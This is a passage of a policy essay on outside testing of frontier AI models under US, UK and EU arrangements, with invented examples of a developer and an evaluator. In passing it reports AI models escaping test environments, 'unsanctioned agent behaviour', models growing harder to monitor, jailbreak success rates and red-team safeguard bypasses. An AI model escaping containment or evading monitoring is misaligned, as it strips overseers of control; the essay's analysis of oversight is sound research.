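The most direct response came from HackerOne, which runs programmes through which outsiders report security flaws. In January 2026 it introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to waive some of their terms of service, and to support the researcher if someone else sues. The commitment is voluntary and covers only systems the company owns or controls. It does not guarantee that a researcher's account will stay open. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but customers have not necessarily adopted the safe harbour.

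CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reported that month that OpenAI and Anthropic kept more control over outside research. OpenAI selected the members of its network of testers and decided which of them to use. Anthropic told researchers in its disclosure policy not to reveal a security flaw to anyone else without notice from the company. It said that it supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing. The policy lets Anthropic delay publication, which is reasonable while attackers can still exploit the flaw, but a fixed limit like the 90 days in the 2024 proposal would protect researchers better.

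Legal protection in the United States still came mainly from rules written for computer security. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Companies can still sue, and HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, describes the exemptions from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act as limited. It also notes that the OECD and the EU have promoted immunity for researchers who work within authorised disclosure schemes.

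The gap matters most for research that has little to do with security. At a workshop that Stanford and other universities held in October 2024, the lawyer Harley Geiger said the law needed to explicitly cover tests for bias, discrimination and harmful outputs, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). A researcher who shows that a chatbot gives worse medical advice to one ethnic group has not found a security flaw, so she may not count as a security researcher.

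## Government testing by agreement in the United States and the United Kingdom

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute obtain unreleased models under voluntary agreements. A government can pass a law compelling access instead of accepting a company's terms of service, but neither country has given its institute that power. A developer can therefore decline, postpone or limit a test, as it can with a private evaluator such as METR.

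### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models to it since 2024. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with fewer safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests can take place in classified environments. CAISI did not say in its announcement how long before release it receives a model, what a developer can declare confidential, or whether a developer can object to publication.

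The agreements are not contracts, and a company can withdraw at any time, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. CAISI has no power to demand documents or delay a release. If Halden, the invented developer from earlier, discovered that its new model could shut down a power grid, it could still legally release the model without letting CAISI test it.

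CAISI can test a model without an agreement if the developer has published its weights. In 2025, it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common trick for getting past guardrails, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI has announced no agreement with DeepSeek, so it seems to have published these damaging findings without the developer's consent.

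The US government had an interest in the outcome of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The figures may still be right. Anyone can download the same DeepSeek models and repeat the public tests, though not the private ones that CAISI built with universities and other agencies.

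### The UK institute and the models it did not get

The UK institute has no statutory powers either. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether it would get them, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

The institute has nonetheless published findings about models from developers that cooperate with it. Computer Weekly's article *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* says that, according to the institute's first trends report, every system it had tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass. In the spring of 2026, about a week after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, ministers told companies in the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* that the institute had found the model substantially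 better at cyber offence than any it had assessed before.

Developers also report some of the institute's work themselves, and they choose which findings to include. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the UK institute first. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the United States. The decision is therefore unlikely to have been retaliation for the report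 the institute had recently published on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5.

A different explanation emerged later that month, when a British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until American authorities had tested them (published in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

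A short delay is sensible if a model can find security holes in government computers, because the government will want to close them before more people get the model. But nobody announced a time limit for the delay.

The companies also had reason to take the request seriously, since ignoring it would have risked an order to suspend access to their models. Earlier in 2026, the administration had forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, as MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* described.

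It is unclear how many models were withheld from the UK institute. OpenAI and Anthropic released three more on 22 September, but ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that neither company confirmed withholding them from the institute. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only a few weeks earlier. Mythos 5.1 is the only model to which the institute itself has publicly reported being refused access.

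On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the restriction had ended and the institute would again receive the most powerful models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites a report that he had lobbied for the change. The institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. When reporters asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country using somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

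### What governments may prefer to keep unpublished

In June 2026, American officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI, the government's own testing unit, to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order. They had already made it take down the May announcement of its agreements, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, urged officials to preserve the unit's power.

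CAISI stopped publishing its research during the implementation of an order and had still not resumed by 8 November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Members of Congress had asked in August why it had stopped. Because the pause had no end date, it was hard to distinguish from a veto.

CAISI still issued general advice, though the public cannot learn from it how any particular model performed. In October, under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, it joined two security agencies in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. They include working with independent external auditors, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

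Secrecy can be justified when a report would help attackers, but it is harder to justify when the motive is political, as it appears to have been in one earlier case. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems, including Meta's Llama, in an exercise run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body. They found 139 new ways around the safeguards, but the institute never published the report. People familiar with the matter said officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former employee said such studies had been very difficult to release under President Biden too. The sources are anonymous and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the motive remains uncertain.

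The US government also buys AI models. CAISI helps the General Services Administration, which buys for other federal agencies, to evaluate models before agencies use them. A draft clause for its contracts would give the government a right to test a supplier's system for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. As a buyer, the government has leverage that CAISI lacks, because Halden would have to accept the tests to get the contract. But the government would be testing for its own purposes, and the administration did not tell FedScoop whether it planned to publish the results.

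Once agencies rely on a model, the government has another reason not to disclose its weaknesses. The National Security Agency was using Mythos in the spring of 2026, even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing some military uses. Publishing a weakness could show an adversary where to attack, and it could also embarrass the officials who chose the model. If the government stayed silent, outsiders could not tell which of these it was trying to avoid.

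Officials can also influence the evaluators directly. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes the decision partly to hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer. By November CAISI had no permanent head, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring CAISI more money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

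British ministers have different interests because the UK has no major developer of its own and wants a leading role in international AI safety. Its institute therefore needs American companies and the American government to keep supplying models. De Zoete credits "trusted relationships" for the institute's access. This dependence gives the institute the same reason to stay on good terms with developers that METR has acknowledged. No published evidence shows that the institute has softened a finding for this reason.

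### The executive order on testing before release

The order Trump signed on 2 June encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that earlier drafts had set 90 days. The cut followed objections from the industry and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

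Thirty calendar days contain about 21 business days, just over the 20 that AEF-1 says evaluators often need. Dave Kasten of the non-profit Palisade Research told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. But the order asks for access "up to" 30 days ahead, according to MeriTalk, so a developer that offered one week would apparently still comply. A developer can also refuse to take part. If it does take part, it cannot hire or dismiss the testers, who work for the government.

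The order required a detailed framework by 1 August. The administration finished it on time but kept it private. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies outside the briefings could struggle to decide whether to take part in a scheme they had not seen. In September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). While it stays secret, the public cannot know whether a participating developer may narrow a test or keep the results confidential.

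### What the White House accord says about auditors

On 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred term for AI). They agreed to four layers of control: safeguards on their models, an internal team to check the safeguards, an outside assessment, and oversight by a board committee.

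For the third layer, each company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" that will assess whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted, so each company chooses its own.

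The words "as intended" limit the assessment considerably. Suppose Halden intends its monitoring system to review one in every thousand of its agents' actions, and Fenwick, the invented evaluator, finds that it does exactly that. Halden passes, although a monitor that misses 999 out of 1,000 actions may be useless. To give a more useful verdict, Fenwick would have to judge whether the control is good enough, which the accord does not require.

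Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, also objected that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). A firm could help design Halden's safeguards and then assess them. Halden could also choose a narrow scope, and customers might mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

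The outside auditor's reports go to the committee of the company's board, which helps protect against managers who would rather hide a problem, provided that the committee is independent of them. But none of the four commitments requires a company to publish an auditor's findings or protects an auditor from dismissal. Apollo and Transluce negotiated their publication rights at OpenAI themselves.

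On 3 December each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Some auditors may therefore start before the standards exist. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, added that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. By November the administration had not explained how it would check compliance.

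### Bills and state laws that would remove the right to refuse

Congress has considered two main changes. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. This would make CAISI harder to abolish, but according to Transformer, it would keep doing much the same work, so developers could still decline its tests.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July, would go much further. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary by Amuse on X that criticises parts of the bill, large developers would have to undergo yearly independent audits of whether they follow their own published safety plans. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to retain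 a licensed "independent verification organization". It would judge whether the safety plan is adequate if the company follows it, which the accord does not address.

A very large developer could not refuse such an assessment, but it would probably still choose its verifier, because the bill is meant to create a market of competing organisations. A developer that dislikes a strict verifier might therefore hire a lenient one. To limit this risk, the Commerce Department would license verifiers under rules on conflicts of interest, and Congress's audit office would examine the market's independence every year. The government could also revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable, according to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for this model. These safeguards would work only if the department noticed lenient verifiers before an accident exposed them.

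Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government itself to review the most advanced models. A developer could then neither refuse the review nor choose its reviewer. But the reviewers would work for an administration that has its own interests as a buyer of AI models, and it could silence them as it silenced CAISI.

None of these federal proposals had become law by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the House science committee had approved its share of the wider package but that no part had reached the House floor. By November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would add audits of AI systems that help build new models. The Democrats won both houses in November's elections, so the next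 Congress may take a different approach.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly audits, so they will not be able to refuse one, though they will presumably still hire the auditor. California's scheme only designates organisations as qualified, so a developer can refuse, choose or dismiss an evaluator. The FRONTIER Act could undo some of these state measures. Trahan's office said the original bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, Illinois and New York with federal rules, whereas her new version would override only state laws that are less strict.

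### Would a mandate lose the developers' cooperation?

Supporters of voluntary agreements can point out that under them developers have given CAISI unreleased models and versions without guardrails, and that the agreements are flexible enough to change as the models do. A law would have to define what a developer must hand over, and a resentful developer could then supply exactly that and contest every further request. Government testers also need engineers who will explain odd results and fix broken accounts, even on weekends, and a law cannot make engineers willing to help.

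Sacks and other advisers also warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of useful products. That concern applies less to a short test with a fixed deadline than to an open-ended review.

The main reply is that the cooperation was never entirely voluntary. The Next Web argues that developers accept testing partly because they expect legislation if they refuse. If so, their cooperation depends largely on the threat of a mandate and may weaken if Congress seems unlikely to act. In 2026 the administration also restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models and delayed GPT-5.6, although by Transformer's account CAISI's tests had little influence on the decisions about Anthropic. A company that faces such measures has good reason to cooperate with government testers, whatever the agreement says.

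Voluntary terms also work least well for the models that most need testing, because a developer with something to hide has the most to gain by refusing. A law could address this by setting a minimum, such as four weeks of access to a version without safeguards, and leave the institute free to negotiate for more. The European Union already has compulsory powers over developers of the largest models.

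In June 2026, however, the government stopped its own institute from publishing, and in September it asked developers to withhold models from an ally's testers. Compulsory access would have solved neither problem. In May, Emma Hatheway had objected to the kind of government review then under discussion. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argued that a review staffed by intelligence officials and shaped by industry would be no improvement on trusting a few chief executives. Hatheway favours testing by universities and non-profits with money from several sources. A law that compelled developers to submit their models would also need to give the institute a right to publish its findings within a fixed time, even if the White House objected.

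## European Union law: objection without a right of refusal

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, order a developer to open its model for testing, a power that the American and British testing institutes lack. The Commission does most of this work through its AI Office. A developer can object at several stages but cannot veto the evaluation, and most of its objections do not delay it.

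The power covers general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, such as assessing dangers and reporting serious incidents. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Suppose Halden, the invented developer from earlier, sells such a model in Europe, and outside experts begin to suspect it can break into hospital networks.

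### From an alert to a request for information

A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons, and name a contact at the developer. Halden has no right to a hearing at this stage.

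*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which contains the panel's detailed rules, then gives the AI Office two weeks to process the alert. If the office asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start once the alert is complete. The office can close the alert or start using its powers. It can also open a case without an alert, so the panel cannot block a case by withholding one.

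The usual next step is a request for information. *Article 91* lets the European Commission demand the documentation that Halden must keep under the Act, and anything else needed to check whether Halden complies. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose and set a deadline, but the Act doesn't fix the length of that deadline. Halden can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes. The original deadline applies until the Commission agrees to extend it, after considering whether the reasons are good enough and whether waiting would harm the investigation.

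Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with Halden. It may hold another before ordering access to the model, to ask about internal tests and safeguards. Halden cannot insist on a dialogue, and no rule limits how long one can last. The European Commission says it prefers to start with less formal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these are not enough. A developer that answers every question, but slowly, could probably delay an evaluation by months, though only for as long as the AI Office is willing to keep talking.

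### The Commission's own evaluation

The European Commission's text of *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test the model itself on either of two grounds. The office can check compliance when the information it requested is insufficient, though Halden could contest this by arguing that its answers were complete. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level, regardless of the quality of Halden's answers. In both cases the office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the Board's approval.

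*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before the powers took effect, sets the rules for such a test. In its decision, the Commission must specify the kind of access it wants and the deadline for Halden to provide it. It can ask for source code, the model's weights, and every level of access that Halden gives its own employees. Halden must ensure that no technical limit seriously impedes the evaluation. The Commission can also require Halden to switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the testers tried.

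On paper, the Commission has more power than OpenAI gave its embedded assessors in November 2026. Those assessors had to negotiate the scope of their work, while the Commission sets the scope itself, provided that the access it demands is appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. Halden can argue that a demand is excessive, but it has to comply unless the Commission or a court changes the order.

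Halden has a separate right to object to the testers. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and Halden can submit "reasoned observations" if it believes one of them lacks the necessary expertise or independence. The Commission may dismiss an expert if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not qualify. A plausible suspicion would not meet this standard. The evaluation does not pause while the Commission considers the objection. OpenAI, by contrast, must approve each Transluce employee before the pilot can begin.

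The Commission must also consider for itself whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the two have had a contract within at least the previous 12 months. Contracts with any other developer count too, so a tester who had just worked for Halden's closest rival would have to explain that work. AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, has no such look-back period. But the Commission only has to "take into account" these ties, so a recent contract does not automatically exclude an expert.

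### Trade secrets

Halden might object that its source code is too valuable to show to anybody. The Act addresses this concern by protecting the code after Halden hands it over. *Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Outside experts must also promise confidentiality, and the Commission checks their security arrangements before appointing them.

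Once the Commission has opened formal proceedings, disputes over confidentiality follow a short timetable. The Commission can ask Halden to justify each confidentiality claim, document by document, and to supply a redacted version with a short description of every cut. If Halden misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission disagrees with a claim, Halden has one week to object. The Commission can then issue a decision with reasons and disclose the material no sooner than a week after notifying Halden. The investigation can continue during the dispute.

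In Brussels, an official who does not work for the developer decides what to cut from a report, and can disclose even a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. Private evaluators have no such official, and Anthropic decided what to cut from METR's report.

The implementing regulation also lets outsiders check secret evidence. A company accused of breaking the rules can name outside lawyers and technical experts to read the Commission's file without redactions. They cannot be employees of the company or pass on what they read, and they must tell the Commission if they join the company or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation's end. In exceptional cases the Commission can still withhold documents. A similar arrangement might have addressed Anthropic's worry about giving METR's full report to people outside the company, at least if the readers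 had the expertise to understand it.

None of this guarantees that the public will learn the result. Article 92 does not require the Commission to publish an evaluation, and the European Commission's *Recital 167* lists public and national security among the interests that confidentiality should protect. Suppose the AI Office found that Halden's model could break into hospitals. Halden could not veto the finding, but the Office could order changes without making the finding public, and patients and hospital managers might never hear of it.

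### Fines and the Court of Justice

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 101*. The same limit applies to a developer that ignores a request for information or gives misleading answers. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. For Halden, with a turnover of €2 billion, it would be €60 million.

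Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send Halden its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The written reply can run to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence, and Halden can ask to see the file before replying. These rights may delay the fine considerably, since the Commission has no deadline for its decision, but they don't suspend the order to provide access.

A rich developer might accept a €60 million fine to keep a damaging fact hidden, but the Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn or recalled. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is a serious risk to health, safety or another public interest and an initial review suggests an infringement. Halden could most reliably avoid an evaluation by staying out of the EU market, but for a large developer that would cost far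 more than the fine.

Halden can take the Commission to court. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* reproduces the Act's statement that the Court of Justice of the European Union can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act. Under the general rules of EU law, Halden has two months to sue, and suing does not suspend the decision. To get a suspension, Halden must ask the court for one and show that waiting for a judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm. That would be hard to show where Halden only has to reveal its secrets to officials who must keep them confidential.

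Litigation could still take years, and the Commission might choose to wait for the outcome. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but that period stops running while a case about its decision is before the Court, so prolonging the case would not use up the time. Appealing a fine is also risky, because the Court can increase the amount as well as reduce or cancel it.

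### Conflicts of interest on the scientific panel

The Commission appointed all 60 members of the scientific panel on 1 June 2026. They serve in a personal capacity for two years at a time, and the AI Office pays them for the tasks it gives them. At least four-fifths must be nationals of an EU country or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and no country may have more than three.

During their term, members may not be employed by any AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They also may not take instructions from anyone. Candidates declare any interest that might reasonably seem to compromise them, including relevant facts about close family, and update the declaration when their circumstances change. The European Commission publishes these declarations with the members' biographies. The AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks these rules.

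The ban does not cover some ties, which experts only have to disclose. It does not apply to past employment, so Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, was able to join. Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, is also a member, and Apollo now has an agreement to assess OpenAI. The regulation does not specify whether a contract held by an expert's employer counts as the expert's own. A stricter rule would have excluded some of the few people who have tested advanced models from the inside, but a member with ties to OpenAI has an obvious reason to stay out of a case involving the company.

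The Commission can keep such members away from particular work. It considers conflicts of interest when it chooses a task's lead expert (the rapporteur) and up to two contributors. If it hires a member to help evaluate a model, it must also check whether that would bias the member's existing panel work, and reassign that work if so.

The regulation does not explicitly require a panel member with a conflict of interest to abstain from voting on an alert, and leaves the details to the panel's own rules of procedure. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 of 60, so a few experts with a grudge against Halden could not issue one by themselves. If the threshold stays at 31 when members abstain, abstaining has the same effect as voting against. For example, if ten members abstained, an alert would need 31 of the remaining 50 votes, or 62 percent. A request that the Commission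 demand information from a developer needs the support of only 20 members, a third of the panel, but the AI Office can refuse it.

### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Commission will probably evaluate few models itself. Most external testing under the Act is likely to come from evaluators whom developers choose under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but it does not require them to use outsiders. The Code goes further, but it is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

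A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. It is exempt if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment, or if the signatory searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain to the AI Office which exemption applied.

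Both exceptions depend first on the developer's judgement. Halden could describe its new model as a minor update, or set security requirements so demanding that no evaluator met them. The AI Office can question Halden's explanation, but perhaps only after the model has reached customers.

The Code sets stricter rules for what happens after release. Signatories must give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, again unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and publish what they find. A signatory's disclosure policy can delay publication for at most 30 business days after the signatory learns of the finding, unless publishing would materially increase a systemic risk. Signatories therefore do have a right to delay publication, with a fixed time limit like the one the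 people who signed the open letter wanted for redactions.

How much an evaluator may see is vaguer. The Code calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, tried to give each phrase a practical meaning. They separated access to the model, information about it, and time to test it, and then combined these into three levels:

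- AL1, which they match to best practice, lets evaluators put questions to the model and read its answers, with little background information. They consider it suitable for a small update or a model with low systemic risk.
- AL2, which they match to the state of the art, adds a limited view inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and substantial information. It might suit a model with significantly greater abilities than the last.
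- AL3, which they match to more innovative methods, allows full access to the model's internal workings, including the ability to train it further, and comprehensive information. It is meant for a step-change in abilities, or for cases where the decision to release depends on the result.

The level of access can determine what an evaluator finds. Suppose Fenwick, the invented evaluator, asks Halden's model to break into a practice hospital network and the model fails. With AL1 access, Fenwick may be unable to tell whether the model lacks the ability or safety training is suppressing it. With AL3 access, Fenwick could train the model a little further on similar tasks and see whether the ability appears.

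Charnock and colleagues say they believe their levels match the Code, but neither the Code nor the Commission has adopted that match. They expect the standards to change, but for now a developer could plausibly defend AL1 as "best practice" even for a powerful model. How much time evaluators should get is just as open to argument. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

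They acknowledge that deeper access could help an evaluator leak a design or misuse a model without safeguards, and that it takes up the developer's staff time. They think temporary accounts, audit trails and supervised reading rooms, which other industries already use, could control most of these risks. That seems right for theft, but less so for ideas an evaluator remembers.

### How a platform can object under the Digital Services Act

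Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, handles such objections more precisely. Article 40 lets approved researchers use unpublished company data to study the risks of very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researcher applies to a national regulator, which sends the request to the company if it approves.

The platform then has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend the request. It can do so only on the grounds that it does not have access to the data, or that providing the data would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way of providing the data, or other data that would be good enough for the research. The regulator has 15 days to decide.

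Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether an invented video platform, Lumo, steers people towards false medical advice. On 1 February 2027, Lumo receives a request from the regulator to provide, by 15 March, the recommendations that 100,000 anonymised accounts received and the exact scores its software gave each video. Lumo fears that a rival could use the scores to copy its software. It has until 16 February to object, and on that day it offers to replace each exact score with one of ten bands.

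The regulator must decide by 3 March. If it thinks the bands are sufficient for the research, it amends the request and sets a new deadline, perhaps 17 March. If it thinks the researcher needs the exact scores, it rejects the amendment and Lumo still has to deliver everything by 15 March. The objection gives Lumo a fair chance to protect its software and, in this example, delays the researcher by two days at most. She also knew from the start when she would have an answer.

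The AI Act has no comparable procedure for a developer that objects to an access order. Halden can ask for more time or complain about an expert, but it need not offer an alternative, and the Commission has no deadline for answering. The Commission is also less neutral than Lumo's regulator, because it is judging an objection to its own investigation. A procedure like Article 40's would work well for a demand for Halden's weights. Halden could propose that its own computers be used for the testing, and the Commission would have to decide within 15 days whether that was enough.

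Trade secrets would still be a broad ground for objecting, and a regulator without technical staff might accept a weak claim. But the EU has penalised a company for obstructing researchers. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for breaches of the Digital Services Act, one of which concerned researchers' access to public data.

### What the Commission had used by December 2026

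The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or later. It did not change the dates for the rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since 2 August, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model.

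The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to the 29th. Some questions concerned security and independent external evaluations. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data.

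In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times their models had escaped from test environments, where these incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

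Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had announced no evaluation under Article 92 and no fine under Article 101, so nobody yet knows how a developer would respond to an order for access or how a court would treat a challenge.

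The evaluation power could go unused because the AI Office has too few people or because the American government applies pressure. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the non-profit Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. After the EU announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". The Commission can open an evaluation but is not required to, so it could yield to such pressure by not opening one. Pour Demain and other groups have urged EU leaders to follow the requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines.

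The two companies may also be able to object that the Act does not cover the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and some legal experts argue that the exemption applies because the incidents happened during tests. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply the rules to the testing phase itself, but would apply them once a model escaped and affected the EU market. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

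The text gives the Commission some support, since developers of models with systemic risk must assess the dangers that arise from development as well as from sale and use. But that duty fits poorly with the exemption. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, also notes the experts' doubts about the Act's scope. If a court preferred the narrower reading, a developer could keep a dangerous research model beyond the Commission's reach as long as it did not release the model.

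## Drug trials: what happened when sponsors controlled publication

Nobody has measured what the public loses when a developer can block an AI evaluation. Medicine has better evidence, because drug companies have long paid universities to test their products, and researchers have compared the terms and results of those trials with what journals published.

### Betty Dong's thyroid study

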